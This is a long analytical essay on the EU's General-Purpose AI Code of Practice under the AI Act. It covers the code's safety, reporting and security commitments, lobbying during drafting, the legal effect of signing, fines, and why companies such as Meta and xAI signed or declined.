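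The code sets no common limit for an acceptable risk. Each company that signs defines its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough, so it has an incentive to be lenient, as banks had with their internal models. The main check is outside testing. Independent evaluators must help test a model before release unless an exception applies, for instance because the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety protections, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules for publishing their findings.

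The company puts the results in a model report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company must explain in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report immediately.

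Torchio and Goodger object that regulators may learn about a dangerous new ability only once the model is on sale. The framework reaches the AI Office earlier, but it describes the company's general plan, not a particular model's test results.

The security commitment is more precise. Signatories must protect their models against insiders and outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company can replace some of the protections the code lists with others that serve the same purpose. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

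Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
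| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The remaining commitments concern record-keeping and responsibilities within the company. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

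### The providers' separate workshops

Providers met the chairs in separate workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Other participants attended large online meetings where they could speak only if they had a slot. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

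In a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the developers had far more time with the people writing the text.

Peukert defends the arrangement. He argues that the Act invites providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while others may "support the process". He adds that only providers can sign the code, that they know the technology best, and that the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked. Peukert has an interest in defending a process he helped run, but his reading of the Act is sound and justifies separate workshops for providers. It does not explain why other participants never received the minutes, which the investigation's sources say the organisers had promised them.

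The complaints grew in the final months. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less open around the time of the third draft. These accounts are hard for outsiders to check because the chairs cannot disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission.

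Some rightsholders and campaigners considered the procedure unfair even without secret drafts. The European Writers' Council complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure", and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Small organisations often had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the process as inclusive found its pace and the technical knowledge it required were barriers.

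### Pressure from companies and governments

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft told member states that the draft went beyond the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

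The US government supported the companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could kill AI, and that month the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology firms. In April Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission also used the letter to push for a pause in applying the AI Act.

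A news report in late May claimed that the Commission was considering such a pause. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission had considered one only if problems arose with the technical standards. The duties for general-purpose models took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised in February that the code would not create "any extra burden".

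Members of the European Parliament made the opposite objection. In March 2025, a group that included lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the agreed law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The companies and the lawmakers could both accuse the chairs of departing from the Act because it defines systemic risk so broadly.

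### Did lobbying weaken the text?

The best-documented dispute concerns discrimination. The second draft required providers to assess "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many companies use a biased model to make important decisions about people. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that this be made optional. The third draft made it optional, which Corporate Europe Observatory considers a victory for the two companies. Under the final text, signatories must consider non-discrimination, among other subjects, when they look for further risks, but a signatory can conclude that the risk is not systemic in its case.

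In the statement they published with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter defended a narrow reading of the law, writing that the core of the definition of systemic risk is whether a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They were discussing which companies the rules should cover, but the same reasoning could justify the change on discrimination, since a simple program for scoring loan applicants can discriminate too. But the Act's definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a biased model can pass its faults on to thousands of products. The identical wording proves that the companies coordinated or worked from a common text, but not that the chairs moved the passage because of it.

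On copyright, the second draft would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such rules would reverse the burden of proof. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" and replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. The chairs justified the third draft as a whole on grounds of proportionality, the principle that no measure should impose a burden excessive for its purpose. Writers replied that they cannot complain about the use of their books if they never learn which books a company used. These changes are stronger evidence of company influence than the dispute over discrimination, because the wording of the Act gave the companies less support on copyright. Signatories must still obey copyright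 law, whatever the code requires.

Torchio and Goodger also criticise the removal of whistleblower protection from the final text. The second draft had a separate commitment on it, but the final text mentions informing staff of the company's policy and not retaliating against them only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The chairs acknowledged that existing legal protection was limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel. Torchio and Goodger do not connect this change to any company's request.

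The final text still requires an assessment, at least every year, of whether a company's framework is adequate, so they are wrong to call this another cut. The chairs also kept independent testing, although companies had resisted it. The Parliament's lead negotiators, who had followed the drafting closely, said in July that the compromise "retains core protections".

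## August 2025: what signing the code does in law

The code had no legal effect when the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It gained some on 1 August, when the Commission and the AI Board each found it adequate, one day before providers' duties began to apply. How much legal effect it gained depends on a few loosely drafted sentences in Articles 53, 55 and 56 of the AI Act.

### Three ways to show compliance

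Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can show that it meets its duties by relying on a code of practice, complying with a harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

As worded, the provision requires a provider to offer alternative means if it does not adhere to an approved code "or" does not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, this includes every signatory, because no harmonised standard exists, and the permission to rely on a code would be worthless. The sensible reading is that only a provider that does neither has to offer an alternative. The European Commission (2025) adopted that reading in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, where it asks for "other adequate means" only from providers outside the code.

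The choice affects who has to prove what. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company protects its most capable model well enough against theft. If the company meets a harmonised standard for this, the Office has to show that the company does not comply with the Act. If the company follows the code, it can produce its security plan and records as evidence, and the Office will start from those but can still conclude that the protection is not "adequate". If the company designed its own security system, it must first explain why that system satisfies the Act.

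Providers can rely on the code only for the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Other duties apply to signatories as they do to everyone else, as the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For instance, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the conditions for systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there, and all providers must cooperate with the authorities.

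### No standard for general-purpose models

No company can yet use a harmonised standard to show that a general-purpose model complies. Under Article 40 (quoted on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 40* page), the presumption of conformity can extend to these models, but only after the Commission has requested a standard, reviewed the finished text and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

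The Commission has made such a request for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's questions and answers on standards. In early December 2026, the Commission's page about the AI Board listed no request for general-purpose models, but it included a report on the further standards that member states would like to see in the next 12 months.

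MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the delay is deliberate because the Commission wanted to test the code first. Article 40 requires the Commission to issue its requests "without undue delay", but the words "as applicable" for general-purpose models leave it some room to wait. The Commission may also write common specifications itself if the standards bodies are late or do poor work, but only after it has made a request.

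The Commission describes the code in its guidelines as a "temporary tool" until standards are ready. It has not requested those standards, so the code could remain in use for years. The delay also suits the Commission as enforcer, because providers bear the burden of proof until a standard exists.

### The assessments of 1 August 2025

Article 56(6) requires a published assessment, so the Board issued an adequacy assessment and the Commission issued an opinion. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found the code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and sets clear objectives.

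The opinion also dealt with the performance indicators that the chairs had dropped in the third draft. The Act asks for indicators only "as appropriate", and the Commission considered the code's reporting commitments adequate for now, but reserved the right to reassess the code later. It stressed that following the code does not replace a company's other obligations under EU law, especially on copyright.

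The finding concerns the text of the code and does not certify any company. A signatory that ignores its commitments gains nothing from the finding. The Commission's opinion was also not an independent check, because its own AI Office had organised the drafting. The Board was more independent, since the member states had contributed little to the text.

### What "approved" meant

The Act refers to an "approved" code, but until July 2026 it did not make clear what counted as approval. Article 56(6) contained two procedures, the published assessment and an implementing act by which the Commission could "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union". The Commission never adopted an implementing act for the code. If approval required one, the EU had no approved code in August 2025, and signatories arguably still had to show alternative means of compliance.

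The wording favours that stricter view. Article 56(6) used the verb "approve" only for the implementing act. Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, originally included the phrase "implementing acts to approve those codes of practice" and referred to the procedure in Article 56(6). The Commission seemed to agree at first. In its questions and answers on the code, as Peukert quotes them, it stated that a code approved by implementing act would obtain general validity, "meaning that" adherence would become a way to demonstrate compliance.

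Peukert concedes that the wording points this way but concludes that the assessment was enough. He argues mainly from two other EU laws that appear to have influenced Article 56, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Under the data protection law, a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct by giving an opinion on it, and the Commission can decide separately to give the approved code general validity. A code can therefore be approved without having general validity.

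Practice under the Digital Services Act is similar. In February 2025, the Commission issued an opinion endorsing a code on disinformation, and a board of national regulators endorsed it separately, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

Peukert also argues that the procedure for a code should match the code's legal effect. Adherence to a code only helps a provider show that it complies with the law, so a published assessment is sufficient. General validity could have affected companies that never signed, which would justify a formal act under the control of the member states.

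Two other passages in the Act support his conclusion. The sentence that lets providers rely on a code refers to codes "within the meaning of Article 56" and does not mention approval. Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to write common rules if the AI Office found a code "not adequate", so the test for a code was adequacy.

The Commission settled the question in practice with its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a code "assessed as adequate" as sufficient. The 2026 amendment deleted the sentence on implementing acts but left the words "approved code" in Articles 53 and 55, where they can now refer only to the assessment. For the eleven months before the amendment, Peukert's reading is probably better, though the drafters could have prevented the dispute by using the same word throughout. Few companies had a reason to raise it, because signatories wanted the code to count and non-signatories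 had to show alternative means of compliance on either reading.

### Rights and promises

The Commission advertises several advantages of signing. The table separates those that come from the Act from those that depend on the Commission's policy.

| Advantage | Where it comes from | What a signatory can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Using the code to demonstrate compliance | Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | A legal right, limited to the chapters it has signed |
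| Credit for its commitments if the Commission sets a fine | Article 101(1) and the guidelines | The Commission must consider them but need not reduce the fine |
| Supervision that concentrates on adherence to the code | Guidelines | Policy |
| Fewer requests for information and for access to models | Guidelines | Policy, and only implied |
| Patience with gaps during the first year | Questions and answers | Policy, which ended on 2 August 2026 |

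The most valuable promise is probably the one about supervision. Officials who check adherence to the code go through a list of measures that the company knows in advance, whereas an inquiry into whether it has reduced "systemic risks" could cover almost anything. But the Commission has said that it may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and they do not prevent it from investigating a signatory under the Act itself.

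According to the Commission's guidelines, providers that don't sign the code "may" receive more requests for information throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Commission does not promise signatories a particular number of requests. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter avoid some requests by answering the questions beforehand, in the frameworks and model reports they must send to the Office, so signing saves them less paperwork than it appears to. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

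In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission promised that during the first year it would not treat signatories with gaps in their compliance as having broken their commitments, or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its separate answers on how to sign, it said only that it would "not necessarily" consider them in breach. The difference hardly mattered, because the Commission could not enforce the rules against anyone before 2 August 2026, so companies that had not signed were equally safe from fines that year. In its guidelines, the Commission also offered all providers help in adapting and promised particular consideration to companies about to release their first model with systemic risk.

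In return, a signatory takes on fairly little in law. The signature form commits it to follow the code, and someone with authority to bind the company must sign. But the Commission maintains that the code "does not impose obligations", and fines under the Act are for breaches of the Act. Skipping a measure in the code therefore does not by itself breach the Act, but it weakens the signatory's evidence of compliance and raises questions about whether it meets the duty behind the measure.

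A signatory can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version.

### How large a fine can be

For a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, the Commission can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × worldwide annual turnover

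The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage sets the limit, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Below that, the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, three quarters of its annual revenue.

These are maximums, and signing does not lower them. The guidelines say that the Commission "may" treat commitments a company has carried out under the code as a mitigating factor, "depending on the specific circumstances". They give no scale of reductions, so a company cannot calculate how much signing would reduce a fine. Under this wording, a company that signs but does not carry out the measures gets no credit.

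Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require it to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. Losing access to the EU could cost a large provider more than a fine of 3% of turnover. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### Signing one chapter at a time

The Act expressly allows only one kind of partial signature. Under Article 56(7), providers whose models do not present systemic risk may adhere to the code only for the duties in Article 53. In practice, they sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55, which do not apply to them anyway. They can still volunteer for that chapter, but the Commission then expects them to name the models it will cover.

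xAI did the reverse by signing only the Safety and Security chapter. One can argue that the Act rules this out. When a law expressly permits one exception, lawyers often infer that it excludes others, and Article 56(7) contrasts the limited option with joining "the full code". The signature form likewise refers to a single code of practice, as do the objectives printed at the start of each chapter.

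The Commission nevertheless accepts partial signatures. Under its guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the code "in that respect", which implies that it keeps the benefit for the rest. Peukert infers that a company could also sign only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter, and concludes that there are in effect three codes.

The Act's structure gives this practice some support. Articles 53 and 55 each separately allow providers to rely on a code, and neither makes reliance on one part conditional on accepting another. A company can therefore plausibly use the code for its Article 55 duties and prove compliance with Article 53 by other means. Separating the Transparency and Copyright chapters is harder to justify from the text, since both fall under Article 53(1) and the Act treats the duties in that article together.

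A court is unlikely to decide the point soon. Companies benefit from the choice, and Peukert doubts that a signatory would challenge an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

### Voluntary in name only?

The argument that the code is voluntary in name only starts with what the Commission expects from companies that don't sign it. They must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, "for instance" through a gap analysis that compares the measures with the code. A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to go through it measure by measure and explain every difference. The Basel Committee's assessors treat countries similarly.

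The code also "informs the European Commission’s assessment" of the methods that non-signatories choose, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI policy research group GovAI. The Commission has already declared the code adequate, and with no harmonised standard available, it is the only method the EU has endorsed in advance. A company that uses its own approach must wait to learn whether that is adequate too.

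Officials have also begun to treat the code much like legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on responsibilities within a company as lawyers would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, along with general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also describes what the measures "require" of providers, without limiting the word to providers that have signed.

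The best counterargument is that a company's alternative to the code has to meet the duties in the Act, not match the code. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. If a company reaches that level with methods the code does not mention, it complies, and the Commission cannot lawfully reject those methods merely because they differ from the code. The guidelines suggest the gap analysis as one way for a company to explain its approach, but do not require it. The EU's Court of Justice, not the Commission, has final authority over what the Act means.

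Non-signatories would face much of their burden even without the code. Someone has to judge whether a company meets a duty as vague as reducing systemic risk, and a company that has followed no recognised method will always have more to explain. The code also gives signatories a lot of discretion, since they set their own risk tiers and run most of their own tests. GovAI complains that providers have too much discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the code dictates what they do.

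The code is voluntary in law, because a company can refuse to sign it and still comply with the Act. Refusing takes more time and leaves the company less certain that it complies. A large developer with its own safety framework and a legal department can write a gap analysis without much difficulty. A small provider has fewer people to do it, and a fine at the €15 million limit would take a larger share of its revenue. The claim that the code is voluntary in name only would become much stronger if the Commission rejected an alternative for departing from the code, without showing that it fell short of the Act.

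## Who signed the code, who did not, and their reasons

Most large Western AI developers signed the code. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed one of the three chapters, and no large Chinese developer signed any of it.

### How the list changed

The Commission asked companies that already had a model on the market to sign before 1 August 2025, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began the next day. It set no deadline, so providers can still sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed.

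An undated version of the European Commission's page listed 28 companies in addition to xAI. By August 2026 the number had fallen to 21, and the list was the same in September. Eight companies had been dropped: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added. The page gives no reason for the removals, so it is unclear whether the eight withdrew or the Commission removed them. None of them is a prominent developer, and every large company that had signed the whole code was still listed.

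### What the signatories said

Several companies signed with open reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, announced on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign. He wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", but he still feared that the code and the AI Act would slow down European AI. In remarks quoted by TechInformed, he worried specifically about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

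Meta had similar complaints. Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that earlier that month, a group representing Apple, Google and Meta, along with several European companies, had urged the EU to postpone the Act by at least two years because companies did not know how to comply. The EU rejected the request, and Google and Meta then made opposite decisions about the code.

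Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents (Hello Partner, 2025). He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. If Microsoft was leaning towards signing before it had studied the final text, its relationship with the regulator may have mattered as much as the wording. When Microsoft signed, its vice president for European government affairs said that the aim was to build trust in its models and that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification".

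Before Meta refused to sign the code, OpenAI and Mistral had said they would. By the end of July, Anthropic had also committed to sign. A year later, an OpenAI executive emphasised the company's close work with the Commission in a comment to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI also explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code.

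Companies probably had motives for signing besides trust and cooperation. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, although the Commission had guaranteed neither. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the code consistently. They can use it to discuss the code regularly with the officials who enforce the Act.

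### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Kaplan said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not say which measures.

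The code leaves a lot open. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, criticised its open-ended search for risks, under which companies must keep looking for any harm a model might cause. Bitkom also considered the risks to fundamental rights and society poorly defined. The European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibilities within a company interprets only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. That commitment requires a company to allocate responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. According to the report, this allocation is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. The report offers a detailed checklist, which companies that signed in August 2025 had lacked for more than a year.

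But most of the uncertainty comes from the Act, and refusing the code does not remove it. The code is more precise than the Act about cybersecurity and deadlines for reporting incidents, so by refusing it, Meta was left with the vaguer text. Giulio Uras, an Italian lawyer quoted by Jackson, argued that because the code is voluntary, companies will comply in different ways and legal certainty will take longer to arrive.

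Signing also leaves some uncertainty, because even a company that carries out every measure gets no presumption of conformity. Meta could reasonably have seen that as a reason not to sign.

Kaplan's second claim is right about the wording of some measures. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not explicitly require independent evaluators, whereas the code generally does. The Act also does not mention a "healthy risk culture" or specify who within a company is responsible for a risk. The October 2026 report compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

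Kaplan's claim that the measures go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is harder to support. A code that only repeated the Act would be useless, and a measure can help a company meet a duty in the Act even if the Act doesn't mention that measure. For example, a company can hardly reduce systemic risks reliably if nobody there is responsible for them. Outside testing is a bigger addition, but it addresses an obvious weakness of letting companies judge their own models. Some members of the European Parliament had the opposite complaint, that the drafts had narrowed the Act.

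Meta's second claim, that the code demands more than the law, is the better reason for refusing, because Meta can comply with the law by its own methods. It could also have signed only the chapters it accepted, since the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025).

How much Meta gains by refusing to sign the code depends on how the AI Office treats other ways of complying. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the Office expects them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Office judges every provider by those chapters, Meta will have to do much of what it rejected or challenge that test in court.

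### Meta signs a different code

Kaplan did not explain how Meta would comply instead. A year later, in July 2026, Meta signed another EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. That code helps companies meet Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated material such as images and video. PPC Land (2026) notes that a company can accept this code and reject the general-purpose one without contradicting itself, because the two codes cover separate duties.

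Meta presented its decision to sign the transparency code as a continuation of its existing work. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), the company's vice president of public policy for Europe, wrote that Meta had been working on labelling since February 2024. Reinisch also warned against a growing number of labels and "additional regulatory complexity for providers", but did not mention the general-purpose code. Meta was still missing from that code's list of signatories in September 2026, so its public position on it had not changed.

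The European Commission (2026) lists the signatories of the content code separately, and not every large company made the same choice on both codes.

| Company | General-purpose AI code, September 2026 | Code on AI-generated content, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | All chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, IBM | All chapters | Not listed |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Not listed |
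| Meta | Not listed | Signed, in the section for providers |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed |

In September 2026, after technology executives met with President Trump, Meta also signed a voluntary American commitment on the safety of advanced AI. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls. These overlap with the parts of the EU code that have the weakest basis in the AI Act's text. Meta evidently does not object to all outside checks, although it may find them easier to accept in a promise that is not tied to a law with fines.

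### xAI's partial signature

On 31 July 2025 xAI announced that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter because it "supports AI safety". According to Reuters, the company called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

xAI must still prove by other means that the documentation and copyright policy for its models, including the one behind the Grok chatbot, satisfy Article 53. It has less freedom over the summary of its training content, for which the AI Office's template is compulsory.

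SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took control of xAI by acquiring X.AI Holdings Corp. with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned share sale. The Commission's list still named xAI in September 2026. Buying a company does not normally cancel its existing undertakings, so the signature presumably still stands. This would be less clear if SpaceX itself began placing new Grok models on the EU market, because the signature form binds the provider that signed it.

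SpaceX has told investors that the AI Act is a particular regulatory risk for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX mentioned laws in California and New York in the same warning.

### The absence of large Chinese developers

TechInformed reported in August 2025 that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were still not on the list in September 2026. But the Act covers Chinese providers that make their models available in the EU, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains.

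There is no direct evidence of why Chinese companies did not sign, but several reasons are plausible. A company with no staff or assets in Europe may doubt that the AI Office could collect a fine from it. A developer that lets anyone download its models can reach European users without selling them anything, and the Act exempts less capable open-source models from some duties. Chinese companies might also be reluctant to send an EU authority detailed information about their most advanced models. Being Chinese does not prevent a company from signing an EU code, since the computer maker Lenovo signed both sections of the EU's code on AI-generated content.

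China belongs to the Basel Committee, and Chinese banks follow the committee's capital standards because Chinese authorities adopted them. The AI code has no such link to a government outside the EU, so each foreign developer decides for itself whether to sign.

### What explains the pattern

Copyright is the best-documented explanation for xAI's decision, because the company gave it as a reason. SpaceX has also disclosed that it is a defendant in a lawsuit over the alleged use of copyrighted works to train its models. If a company signed the Copyright chapter and was then found to have ignored its rules, its opponents could embarrass it by pointing to the commitment it had signed.

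But fear of lawsuits does not by itself explain who signed, because copyright owners have also sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and all three signed the Copyright chapter. Copyright is also unlikely to be Meta's only objection, because Meta could have signed the code without that chapter, as xAI did. There is some indirect evidence that rules on training data worried Meta. In a 2024 letter, Meta, Spotify, SAP and other companies complained that inconsistent decisions by European regulators left them unsure which data they could use. The letter predates the code, so it does not show what Meta thought of the code's own rules.

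Meta may have refused to sign because it released models openly, though this is conjecture. It became known for its Llama models, which anyone could download. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies or force users to install new protections, which makes a model's risks harder to manage after release. However, Mistral is a strong counterexample, because it also offers downloadable models and signed the whole code. Kaplan's statement, as reported, did not mention open release either.

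There is better evidence that companies sign commitments that resemble their existing practice. OpenAI published its comparison with the code, xAI signed the chapter whose aim it supported, and Reinisch linked Meta's acceptance of the content code to labelling work that had begun two years earlier. A company that already does most of what a code requires has less to change if it signs. Some caution is necessary because companies like to present a new commitment as something they already did.

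The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported on the day the list appeared. This hostility to the code cannot explain why Meta refused when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, because all seven had the same government behind them. It may have made refusal less risky for Meta, however. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in August 2026 that Washington could treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A company that expects its government to protect it from enforcement has less reason to seek the regulator's goodwill, but no public statement shows that Meta reasoned this way.

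Dependence on European business customers fits the pattern of signatures better. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow sell AI services to other companies, some of which have their own duties under the Act and need reliable information from their suppliers. Smaller European signatories such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA depend on the same market. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so fewer of its customers would ask whether it had signed. Microsoft's remark about trust also supports this explanation. The evidence is circumstantial, because it rests on what the companies sell rather than how they made the decision.

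More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. A company with many European corporate customers and an established testing programme has more to gain from signing and less to change. Meta and xAI probably had different reasons for not signing the full code, since xAI accepted its longest and most demanding chapter while Meta rejected the whole code.

### What a count of signatures measures

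The number of full signatories fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21, but the code lost no large developer. Google and a start-up with few users each count as one signatory, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the European market the code covers. If Meta signed, the total would rise by only one, but coverage could increase by far more than it fell when the eight companies left.

Some signatories may not have a general-purpose model, because the European Commission also accepts signatures from "potential future" providers. The code's drafters also expected the Safety and Security chapter to concern only a few companies, so many signatories may have signed commitments that do not currently apply to their models.

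Comparing the two EU codes by their number of signatories would be equally misleading. The code on AI-generated content had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, more than twelve times as many as the general-purpose code, but it is also open to organisations that only use AI to produce content. Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania all signed it, and none of them would have a reason to sign a code for model developers.

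A better measure of coverage would be the share of AI use in the EU that involves signatories' models, weighted towards the most capable ones. The Commission's list does not include such figures or show whether a company has kept its promises. The Basel Committee's adoption figures have a similar limit, but the Committee also publishes reviews of what each country's rules contain. For the AI code, much of the comparable evidence goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

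## July to December 2026: the power to extend the code is removed and enforcement begins

Until July 2026 the Commission could, in theory, extend the code beyond the companies that had signed it. Article 56(6) of the AI Act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, after a vote by a committee of member state representatives, and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Commission never used this power, and the EU abolished it on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose AI models.

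### What general validity might have meant

The Act did not define general validity. Peukert takes it to mean that the code would have become the only accepted way to comply, so a company that had refused to sign would have lost its right to use other methods.

Meta, for example, can argue under Article 55 that tests by its own staff are enough. If the code had become the only way to comply, Meta would usually have needed outside evaluators as well.

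On Peukert's reading, the power had a purpose. Even without general validity, the code applied throughout the EU, and signatories could rely on it once the Commission and the AI Board had found it adequate. A formal procedure for granting general validity would have been pointless if it added nothing to this.

The wording of Articles 53 and 55 suggests that a code with general validity would still have been voluntary. Both let a provider outside an approved code show that it complies by alternative means, and neither made an exception for a code with general validity. The Commission's early questions and answers described adherence to such a code as a way to demonstrate compliance, not the only one. The term also appears in EU data protection law, where companies remain free to decide whether to join a code that has general validity. Where the legislators wanted to let the Commission write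 rules for every provider, they said so explicitly, in Article 56(9).

On balance the text supports the narrower reading, but no court ever ruled on it. The uncertainty may have helped the Commission, because a company thinking of refusing to sign had to consider that the code might be imposed on it later.

### How the power disappeared

The Commission itself proposed to give up the power to extend the code. The change was a small part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments mainly about high-risk AI systems, which the Commission presented on 19 November 2025. According to a timeline on Mondaq, the Council took its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament voted in plenary on 26 March. The two institutions adopted the final text on 8 July.

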